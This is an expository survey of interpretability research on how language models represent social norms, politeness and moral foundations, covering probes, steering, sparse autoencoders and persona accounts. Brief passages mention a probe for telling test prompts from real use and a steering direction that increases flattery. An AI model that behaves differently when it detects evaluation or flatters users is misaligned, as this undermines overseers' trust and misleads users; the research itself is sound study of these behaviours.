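# How Language Models Represent Social Norms

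## What a social norm is and how researchers look for one inside a model

A social norm is a pattern of conduct that people in a group expect of one another and back with approval or disapproval, such as queueing or speaking quietly in a library. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most of that text follows social norms. The models thank and apologise, avoid obscenities, and usually judge other people's conduct much as a typical reader would. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model as well as its output. Researchers studying norms ask which computations produce a polite reply, and whether the same ones still operate when the model plays a ruder character.

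### Sanctions and expectations

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind, offer a definition that suits experiments. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they start from sanctions, meaning utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and when that pattern is itself an established habit among a large population of strangers. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, restate this in terms of choices. Picking option *a* over option *a′* in context *c* is normative when people in general habitually approve of picking *a* or disapprove of picking *a′*.

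A social norm is defined partly by its context. Loud talk is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and conduct that suits a judge may not suit a litigant. Researchers who look for rudeness in sentences without considering the setting can at best find part of the norm. Many norms are also implicit. People agree on how close to stand to a stranger without being able to state the rule, so a brain or a network may not store it as a sentence.

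Leibo and colleagues use "convention" for any pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly, for a norm, such as a dress code, that holds because a group or an authority has adopted it, and contrast such norms with moral rules against harm. From here on, "convention" has the narrower sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that norms depend on individuals' expectations. She argues that people prefer to follow a norm if they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a norm of this kind, because people do it regardless of what their neighbours do. The two expectations usually occur together. Most acts that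 people approve of are also common, so a researcher who contrasts approved with disapproved acts may find the model's representation of how common an act is instead of its representation of approval. To tell them apart, the examples need to include common acts that people disapprove of and rare acts that they admire.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, measured both expectations in groups of agents run by language models. Twelve agents played twenty rounds of a game in which each received 10 units and chose how much to put into a pot shared with its group. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which contribution was typical and which was acceptable. Agents that had given less than they called acceptable tended to give more in the next round, by 0.21 units for each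 unit of the gap. The corresponding increase for the gap from what they called typical was 0.17 units. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and showed almost no response to the acceptable amount. The researchers also put each agent's answers into its later prompts, so the questions were an intervention as well as a measurement, and asking them was enough to raise contributions in all four models tested. The study uses the models' own reports to separate processes that look alike from outside, and does not examine the models' activations.

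Four notions recur in the experiments on models. Politeness is wording and manner that show regard for the person addressed. Acceptance by a group is whether its members would welcome or reject a person or an act. A taboo is a norm that draws strong disapproval when someone breaks it, sometimes just by saying a word. Appropriateness, the broadest of the four, is how well conduct fits the situation, role and culture in which it occurs. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a customer-service agent.

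### Recognising a norm and following it

A person can know that waiters expect a 20% tip, feel motivated to follow the rule, and still leave nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) uses this case to show that motivation to comply does not always lead to compliance. It also describes an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich in which one component stores norms in a database and others detect which norms apply and generate the motivation to comply or to punish. Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra, by contrast, argue that some norms are not represented in any individual mind and emerge from repeated interaction.

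The same gap exists in models. Norm recognition means representing that an act would be approved or disapproved of; norm-following means acting in line with the norm. Recognition is easier to establish. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports on recognition, and a model could predict norms this accurately while still behaving very badly.

It is harder to test whether a model follows a norm, because a model that always writes formally will seem to follow the norm in any group that prefers formality. *SCENE* (2026), a test of conduct in group chats, addresses this with seven pairs of opposed norms, such as formal and informal address, or concise and elaborate answers. A model that always writes in its default style can satisfy at most one norm in each pair.

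### Layers, activations and directions

A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has accumulated. Both add to the list and leave the earlier contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

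$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has made its contribution. An activation for one token is therefore a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, with $d$ in the thousands for the open models that researchers usually study.

Much of the field assumes that some properties of a text vary along a line in this space, called a direction. If $\phi$ is the direction for politeness, the projection $\phi \cdot h$ measures how polite the text is, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should make the output more polite. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that changes a behaviour may be only one of several structures that underlie it.

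A linear probe looks for such a direction with labelled examples. It computes

$$p(\text{polite}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels. Researchers commonly take $h$ at the last token, when the model has already processed everything before it, and score the probe on examples kept out of training.

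The difference-in-means method needs no such fitting. It subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set, and steering then adds the result back while the model runs:

$$v = \overline{h(x^+)} - \overline{h(x^-)}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way.

Sparse autoencoders start without labels. An encoder $E$ turns the activation into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, and a decoder matrix $D$, whose columns are the candidate directions or "features", rebuilds $h$ from it. Training minimises

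$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

so that the copy is accurate while few entries of $z$ are active at once. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name.

Patching compares two runs. The researcher runs the model on text $x$, replaces its activation at one layer and position with the activation from text $x'$, and measures how far some output score $m$ moves:

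$$\Delta = m\big(x;\ h_{\ell}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell}(x')\big) - m(x)$$

The score might be the model's preference for "acceptable" over "unacceptable" as the next word.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and take these invented values. Two polite sentences sit at (5, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 5). Two rude ones sit at (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). The "polite minus rude" direction is

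$$v = (4, 5) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$$

Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. The polite mean has a projection of 6.4 onto $u$ and the rude mean has 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9.

Suppose a new sentence is represented by the point (2, 1). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is on the rude side. Steering with $\alpha$ = 0.5 moves the point to (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3), where the projection is 4.5, which is on the polite side. If the later layers use the direction as the researcher hopes, the model's continuation will be polite too.

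Now suppose the second number only records whether the sentence contains the word "please". That coordinate accounts for 16 of the 25 units of the direction's squared length. "Please shut up", at (1, 5), would score 4.6 and be classified as polite. Steering might do little more than add the word "please". The four original sentences could not have revealed this problem, because "please" appeared in exactly the polite ones.

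### What a reading of the activations can show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can pick out information in the activations, but not which information it is using. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label. Researchers therefore run control tasks, in which they give words random labels. If the probe learns those labels equally well, its score reflects its own capacity to memorise.

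Researchers can also check a probe by making the surface cues misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for. The probe on the model Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 94% of ordinary requests, and a classifier that only counted words did so for 83%. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the scores fell to 60% and 39%. The probe clearly used more than vocabulary, though the size of its drop suggests that vocabulary had been helping.

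A prompt's format can mislead a probe more than its wording can. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined a probe meant to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. When real-use prompts were formatted like a benchmark, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on pairs that separated layout from purpose cut the error to 7.2%. Researchers studying norms can take a similar precaution by keeping the topic and wording fixed and varying the setting, so that the same act is acceptable in one version and out of place in the other.

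Even when a probe finds the right information, the model may not use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole did affect the model's behaviour, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect on the answer.

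Patching answers this objection because it changes the computation, but it doesn't identify what information changed. In the toy example, overwriting (2, 1) with (5, 4) transfers every difference between two sentences, including courtesy. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between probing and patching results in image models trained to count objects. Some late activations contained the count but had no effect when patched. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little of the count from them.

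Sparse autoencoders are good at finding candidate features that nobody thought to look for, but they have a weaker record as measuring tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary methods applied to the raw activations across 113 classification tasks. Under standard conditions, adding the feature-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance, and they gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce or labels were noisy. A feature that someone has labelled "rudeness" may also fail to activate on some rude texts because a more specific feature activates instead. Not finding a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent that concept.

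### What steering controls

Steering seems to provide the strongest evidence, because adding the direction appears to change the model's judgement. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judgement itself changes. They mainly used NormBank, a collection of behaviours labelled taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting and circumstances. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify these behaviours in multiple-choice questions, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and computed difference-in-means directions just before the model answered. Steering raised the log-probability of the intended answer relative to its rival by 4.63 more than random directions of equal length did.

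Then they kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If steering changes the judgement, it should push the models towards the intended label's new letter. Across the five other assignments, the push towards the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The lowest value came when A stood for normal, B for expected and C for taboo. With that assignment, an intervention built to favour the more acceptable label moved the models away from it on average.

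Further tests narrowed down the source of the effect. When Gao and colleagues computed the direction at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, the effect almost disappeared. A component holding 15.4% of the original direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the effect. This component lay in the part of the space where small changes shift the model's choice among option letters. Removing it did not reveal a push towards the right label.

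The finding has exceptions in tests on social norms. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people had rated bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning of the labels under all five reassignments. That experiment used earlier layers and did not hold context fixed, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In the Qwen model, meaning also outweighed letters in a larger NormBank test that varied the order and type of the option symbols. Multiple-choice and free-text results disagreed when the researchers applied published steering directions to two older Llama models. A refusal direction raised the multiple-choice score but did not change refusals in free text, while a sycophancy direction increased flattery in free text with no multiple-choice gain. A multiple-choice gain from a "norm direction" is therefore weak evidence until someone has shuffled the letters or checked the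 steered model's free-text answers.

### Three accounts of norm-following

A language model writes in the voice of some character, called its persona. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, has no fixed persona and will continue a sermon or a shouting match. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, makes one persona, the Assistant, the default. This leaves three ways to explain why a model follows norms.

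On the feature account, a model follows norms by using representations of them that work the same way whichever persona speaks. On the persona account, it follows norms because the character it plays would follow them. On the combined account, the model's knowledge of norms is the same across personas, but the persona determines how the model uses that knowledge.

The persona account resembles a theory of human social behavior. Leibo and colleagues propose that people act by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" In their model, a woman called Alice predicts what Alice would do and then does it. The theory draws on how language models work, so it makes the persona account more coherent but is not evidence about any actual network. The persona selection model applies similar reasoning to language models. According to this model, post-training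 selects the Assistant from the many characters a base model can simulate.

The accounts make different predictions. In the table, "reading" means the projection of the model's activations onto a norm direction, which measures how strongly they represent an act as approved or disapproved of.

| | Feature account | Persona account | Combined account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Readings favour approved conduct in any character's speech | Conduct varies with the character the text implies, and readings vary with it | Readings agree across characters; conduct varies |
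| Change of persona | Readings and conduct both hold steady | Readings and conduct change together | Readings hold steady; conduct changes |
| Steering a norm direction | Same effect on conduct in every persona | Works by changing the character, so other traits shift too | Changes judgement in every persona; the effect on conduct differs and may reverse |
| Steering a persona direction | Little effect on norm-following | Many norms shift at once, and readings with them | Conduct shifts; readings do not |

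Two entries need qualifying. A defender of the feature account could say that post-training creates the link between norm representations and conduct. A base model might then recognise norms without following them, and the prediction about personas would apply only to the post-trained assistant. The persona column describes the strict version of that account, in which the characters share no common store of norms. Adding such a store gives the combined account. Its most distinctive prediction is the reversal, in which marking a remark as more offensive should make a character who enjoys giving offence more likely to say it.

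An ordinary steering result will not choose between the columns. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as a change in how probable the model treats some hidden concept $c$, such as a persona, before it takes the prompt into account. With $c'$ for the absence of the concept and $x$ for the prompt,

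$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Steering changes the first term on the right, and examples in the prompt change the second. The researchers fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it took on five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. This result fits the persona account, but the concept in the formula can be anything, and the researchers also applied it to a sentiment task with swapped labels, where no character is involved.

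The formula is useful for testing the table. Steering of a given strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, but how much this changes the probability depends on where a persona starts. Adding 2 to the log-odds takes a persona that is polite half the time to 88%, and one that is polite 1% of the time to only 7%. Comparing percentages would make it seem that the norm direction works in the first persona and hardly at all in the second, when its effect on the log-odds was the same in both.

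## One scale of right and wrong, or several

A model could represent norms on a single scale from good conduct to bad, on which murder, blasphemy and queue-jumping differ only in position, or it could represent different kinds of norm separately. With a single scale, one probe could measure how the model rates any act, and a persona that gave less weight to one norm would probably give less weight to all of them. Early work found one scale, partly because the method was suited to finding one.

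### The moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022), in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases*, looked for a scale of right and wrong in BERT, an early language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They put each of 54 verbs, from "murder" to "congratulate", into ten questions, including "Should I …?", "Is it allowed to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". A version of BERT with further training on whole sentences turned each question into a single list of numbers, called a sentence embedding. They then averaged each verb's ten embeddings into one, $u_i$.

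The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most:

$$m = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (u_i - \bar u)\big)^2$$

They called $m$ the moral direction. The projection $u \cdot m$ is the moral score of any phrase with embedding $u$, and they rescaled the scores so that "kill people" scored −1.

Principal component analysis uses no moral labels, so the result depends heavily on which verbs are analysed. The researchers chose verbs from earlier lists of strongly positive and strongly negative actions and added some neutral ones. For these verbs, $m$ accounted for 25.6% of the variation. For random sets of verbs, the first principal component accounted for about 15%, and its scores correlated at best moderately with people's judgements.

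With the chosen verbs, the scores for new phrases correlated well with people's yes-or-no answers, at 0.78 for 29 participants in Darmstadt and 0.79 for 234 online workers from ten countries. The scores appropriately depended on context, with "killing time" at 0.4 and "killing people" at −1.0. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing a friend's girlfriend", although the online workers mostly approved of eating meat.

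Schramowski and colleagues used the direction as a filter on another model, GPT-2. At each step, the filter scored the whole text with each of GPT-2's most likely next words added, and removed the words whose score fell below a threshold. On prompts that already leaned towards toxic language, the chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71% to 29% at the strictest threshold. BERT scored the text that GPT-2 generated, so the result does not show that GPT-2 has a moral direction of its own, let alone that it uses one. Averaging over ten questions also blurred any difference between what is polite, what is allowed and what is exemplary, so a separate scale for politeness would have been hard to find afterwards.

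The method also depends on the extra training that teaches a model to produce sentence embeddings. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated it in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. When they averaged the token activations of the multilingual model XLM-R, the correlations with human answers ran from −0.30 to 0.10. After they trained the models to produce sentence embeddings, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86, though the models still relied on individual words and misread negation. The low scores don't show that XLM-R lacked moral information before this training. Principal component analysis only finds the largest source of variation, and moral value may have been a smaller one, which a probe trained on labels can find.

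### Six kinds of moral concern

Most researchers who look for several scales take their candidates from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have developed since 2004. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on a handful of distinct concerns. There were originally five, and liberty came later.

| Foundation | Concern | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
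| Care/harm | Protecting others from suffering | Kicking a dog |
| Fairness/cheating | Honest dealing and just shares | Copying answers in an exam |
| Liberty/oppression | Freedom from domination | Forbidding a partner to see friends |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Standing by one's group | Giving a rival the team's plans |
| Authority/subversion | Respect for rank and tradition | Shouting down a judge |
| Sanctity/degradation | Purity of the body and of sacred things | Eating a dead pet |

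In moral foundations theory, care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. People weigh the foundations differently across cultures and across the political spectrum in the United States. Critics have disputed the claim that the foundations are innate and have called the choice of foundations contrived. A rival theory, from Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, traces all moral judgement to perceived harm.

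### Six directions in the OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how the six foundations relate to one another inside three base models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. Most of the results come from OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, working from hand-made examples. One sentence in each pair raised the moral concern, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs, tested it on the other eight, and scaled the probe's weights to length 1 to get a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines between the six foundations' directions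 should be near 1 if the model has only one moral scale and near 0 if it has six unrelated ones.

All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, although a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. At layer 7, the mean cosine over the 15 pairs of foundations was 0.26, with a range from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The mean stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 through the later layers. It was similar in a 7-billion-parameter model and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

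For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that an arbitrary set of concepts does not.

But the size of a cosine depends on the comparison sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of a matched set for each, their mean cosine rose to 0.53. In that design, every probe partly learns what is peculiar about the shared set. In an extreme case, *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) built directions for Kantian and utilitarian ethics in three instruction-tuned models by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction. Only 5–8% of each direction's squared length set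 it apart from the other, and the rest mostly reflected a request to apply some ethical framework. The models still distinguished the two theories, since prompts asking for one or the other pushed their answers in opposite directions.

### What a cosine of 0.26 means

Take six vectors $w_1, \dots, w_6$ of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair, and let $s$ be their sum, which points along their average. Then

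$$\lVert s \rVert^2 = 6 + 30c, \qquad w_i \cdot s = 1 + 5c$$

and the share of each vector's squared length that lies along the average is

$$\frac{(w_i \cdot s)^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2} = \frac{(1+5c)^2}{6(1+5c)} = \frac{1+5c}{6}$$

For $c$ = 0.26, the shared part of each foundation's direction is 2.3/6, or about 38%, and the other 62% or so is specific to that foundation. The shared part would be 100% if the vectors coincided, and 17% if they were all at right angles, because each vector is part of the average.

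Neither part is known precisely. The 38% slightly overstates the shared part, again because each vector is included in the average. With many more foundations at the same cosine, the share would fall towards $c$, which is 26%.

Measurement error has the opposite effect, making the directions look more separate than they are, and it may matter more. Each probe fits 2,048 weights to only 32 pairs, so it picks up a good deal of noise, and random errors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentence pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the old ones, even in the more stable layers. If the estimated directions also had a cosine of 0.8 with the true ones, and their errors were unrelated, the true mean cosine would be 0.26/0.8², or about 0.41, and the average would account for roughly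 half of each direction. So the six directions are clearly not all the same, but it is less certain that the separate part of each is larger than the shared part.

### When the structure forms

The Allen Institute publishes snapshots of OLMo-2 1B from early in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could repeat the measurement as the model learned.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Mean probe accuracy |
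|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The cosine between the directions was close to its final value by step 2,000, shortly before probe accuracy levelled off at about step 5,000. The directions then drifted slowly apart. All of this happened while the model was learning only to predict text, which matters more for the three accounts than the short gap in time.

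The arrangement of the directions did not match the theory's two groups. Reblitz-Richardson compared the cosines within the individualizing and binding groups with the cosines between them, and checked how the difference ranked among all the ways of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth at any layer of the 1B model, which is mild evidence against it. Authority was closest to loyalty, as the theory would predict, but liberty was a close second, possibly because sentences about oppression and disobedience both tend to feature someone in charge.

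The foundations are also not the main way moral sentences differ inside the model. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the 7B model's activations without labels, the groups barely overlapped with the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

### Morality or emotion

The shared part might not be moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more emotional than their neutral partners, and six probes could all pick up on that. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study does not control for this. The non-moral probes included one for sentiment, but the figure of 0.013 averages the cosines among the non-moral directions, so it does not measure how close sentiment is to the moral ones. A proper control would use emotional sentences with no moral content, such as a family grieving after an illness, each with a neutral partner.

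There is reason to expect some overlap between moral judgment and emotion in language models. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports on seven models that judged the same acts with different emotions written into the descriptions. Positive emotions made the models more accepting and negative ones made them less so, enough to reverse up to 20% of the yes-or-no verdicts. Remorse was an exception, since it is unpleasant but made the models more accepting. This suggests the models respond to what an emotion implies about the person as well as to whether it is pleasant.

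### When two foundations conflict

Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Claude wrote 20 short scenarios in which the two conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony, which sets care against authority. A new probe for each pair learned to tell its scenarios from neutral sentences, which gave a dilemma direction $d$. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of $d$ lies in the plane of the two foundations involved, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

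$$S = \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(w_A, w_B)}\, d \rVert^2$$

Averaged over layers, $S$ was 0.091 for the plane of the two foundations in the dilemma, compared with 0.039 for planes of two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The activations therefore carry some information about which concerns are at stake. The two foundations in the dilemma usually contributed about equally. The 7B model gave a similar result.

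That leaves about 90% of each dilemma direction unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself, and that the model holds both concerns in tension before it reaches a judgement. The evidence for this is weak. The dilemmas were short stories and the single-foundation sentences were plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes much of the gap between the two sets of directions to that difference in style. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs, so some of the remainder must be noise. Isolating the conflict would require stories in the same style in which the two concerns agree. The equal contributions don't show that the model is undecided either, because the probes learned to detect dilemmas, not verdicts.

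### Other models and other data

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with 30 published vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. The six directions again had positive cosines with one another. But each foundation's direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation from the original sentences. Much of what a probe learns about "care" is evidently specific to the sentences it was trained on.

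Other model families show separate foundations too. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and their post-trained versions. They computed difference-in-means directions for five foundations, using about 200 short scenarios per foundation. In all seven base models, every direction separated texts about its foundation from a baseline of ordinary norm violations. The separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where it was largest. Post-training strengthened some foundations and weakened others, with no common pattern across models. In Llama-3.1-8B the direction for care became more distinct, while in Qwen2.5-7B all five directions became less distinct.

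Yu and colleagues take this as support for moral foundations theory over the view that morality is all about harm. They also checked their scenarios with a word-based sentiment tool and found no negative sentiment common to all five foundations, which makes it less likely that the directions merely represent unpleasantness. But a defender of the harm theory could easily reply that the directions could differ because the topics do, since stories about loyalty mention teams and families, while stories about authority mention teachers and bosses. Reblitz-Richardson's topic-matched neutral sentences control for topic better.

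A different approach is to train a probe on one kind of moral question and test it on another. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did this in six models with the five parts of a benchmark called ETHICS, which cover duties, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. Probes for duties worked fairly well on virtue, while probes for common sense did little better than chance on justice. They conclude that the models do not represent ethics on a single scale of good and bad, since probes for such a scale should transfer equally well everywhere. Their follow-up tests weaken this argument by showing that the probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. The labels also mean different things in different parts. In the virtue part, a "yes" means that a trait fits a character's behaviour, whether the trait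 is good or bad, so probes could fail to transfer to or from this part even in a model with a single moral scale.

### From English to Chinese

If a moral direction works in a language the probe wasn't trained on, it can't depend on English words alone. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1 in English and Chinese for the virtue and the vice of five moral foundations. Each probe had to distinguish one of these ten concepts from the other nine. All ten are moral, so detecting that a sentence is about morality would not help. The test therefore concerns what is specific to each direction.

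Probes transferred unevenly between English and Chinese. Those for violations of sanctity, such as degradation and impurity, worked well in both directions, while those for violations of fairness and authority, and for the virtue of loyalty, transferred poorly both ways. Probes for several other concepts transferred much better in one direction than the other. Chinese probes for care were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than English probes were on Chinese, while for the virtue of sanctity, English probes transferred better by about 30 points. The researchers attribute such gaps to differences in meaning and suggest, for example, that the Chinese representation of care includes the broader Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence.

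Such gaps can arise without any difference in meaning. Suppose the two languages share exactly the same direction for a concept, and that English examples of the concept project to +3 and other English sentences to −3, while the Chinese values are +3 and +1. The English probe has a cut-off of 0, so it labels every Chinese sentence as an example and is right half the time. The Chinese probe has a cut-off of 2 and gets every English sentence right, which leaves a gap of 50 points. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern after moving probes from plain statements to stories. Overall accuracy was only 61% in the 1B model and 54% in the 7B model, but the probes ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. Ranking pairs in this way would show whether English and Chinese differ in their directions or only in their cut-offs.

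### What this implies for the three accounts

Base models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern, so this ability does not come from the training that creates the Assistant. This fits the feature account and the combined account, which both rely on norm representations shared by the model's characters. It doesn't rule out the strict persona account, because a base model processes every sentence as the work of some implied writer, and the probes may be detecting what that writer would disapprove of. None of these experiments presented the same act to a virtuous character and an immoral one to see whether the probe readings changed.

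These results are also mostly about recognition. Reblitz-Richardson did find that removing a foundation's direction from the 7B model affected its continuations about that foundation more than those about other foundations, but did not compare this with removing a random direction.

If a model had a single moral scale, a persona could only be more or less moral overall, whereas partly separate directions would let a drill sergeant give great weight to authority and little to care. But the overlap between directions complicates the measurement. Care and authority have a cosine of 0.19, so moving the activations 1 unit along the care direction also raises the authority reading by 0.19. If a persona shifts all six readings a little, the cause may be a change along just one direction.

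## Whether conventions are represented apart from morality

The moral foundations leave out much of what a polite assistant does. Nobody suffers when a guest walks past the host at a party or a job application opens with "Hey". A model might represent such breaches of convention as mild moral wrongs, represent them separately from morality, or use one mechanism to judge whether anything is good or bad, including things unrelated to norms, such as a harvest. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question about people.

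### Turiel's tests

Hitting a classmate breaks a school rule, and so does wearing pyjamas to class. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued in a 1983 book that people treat the rule against hitting as moral and the rule against pyjamas as conventional. Three questions distinguish the two kinds of rule.

| Test | Question | Hitting a classmate | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|---|
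| Seriousness | How bad is it? | Very bad | Slightly bad |
| Generality | Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | It depends on the school |
| Independence from authority | Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |

Seriousness is the weakest of the tests, since some moral wrongs are trivial and some conventions matter a great deal. The other two tests concern what makes a rule binding. The rule about pyjamas holds because the school adopted it, so the school can drop it. Hitting someone would still be wrong even if a teacher allowed it.

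The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's work as enormously influential and covers a long debate about whether the distinction exists. Sackris reports in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that recent research has led many to conclude that no specific cognitive process produces moral judgements. Sripada and Stich's model of human norm psychology also supports this conclusion, since it has a single database of norms.

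Researchers can look for such a process directly in a language model, but Turiel's first test suggests one way they could misread the result. Moral breaches are usually more serious than conventional ones, so a direction in the model's activations that separates the two may represent only how bad an act is.

### Morality minus convention

Yu and colleagues built a contrast with convention into their directions. Besides the scenarios for five moral foundations, they used about 200 in which someone merely breaks a social norm, and they cite Turiel's theory as the reason for this choice. Their direction for foundation $f$ at each layer is

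$$v_f = \overline{h(\text{breaches of } f)} - \overline{h(\text{breaches of social norms})}$$

scaled to length 1. In principle, the subtraction removes whatever the activations have in common for any broken norm and leaves what is particular to cruelty, say, or disloyalty.

The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. The models read only the posts, and the researchers compared the projections of posts about each foundation with those of comparison posts. Authority was the easiest of the five foundations to separate. In a typical base model, a random post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a random comparison post 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Loyalty was the hardest, at 56%. In three of the four Llama-3.1 models, posts about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than the comparison posts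 at some layers.

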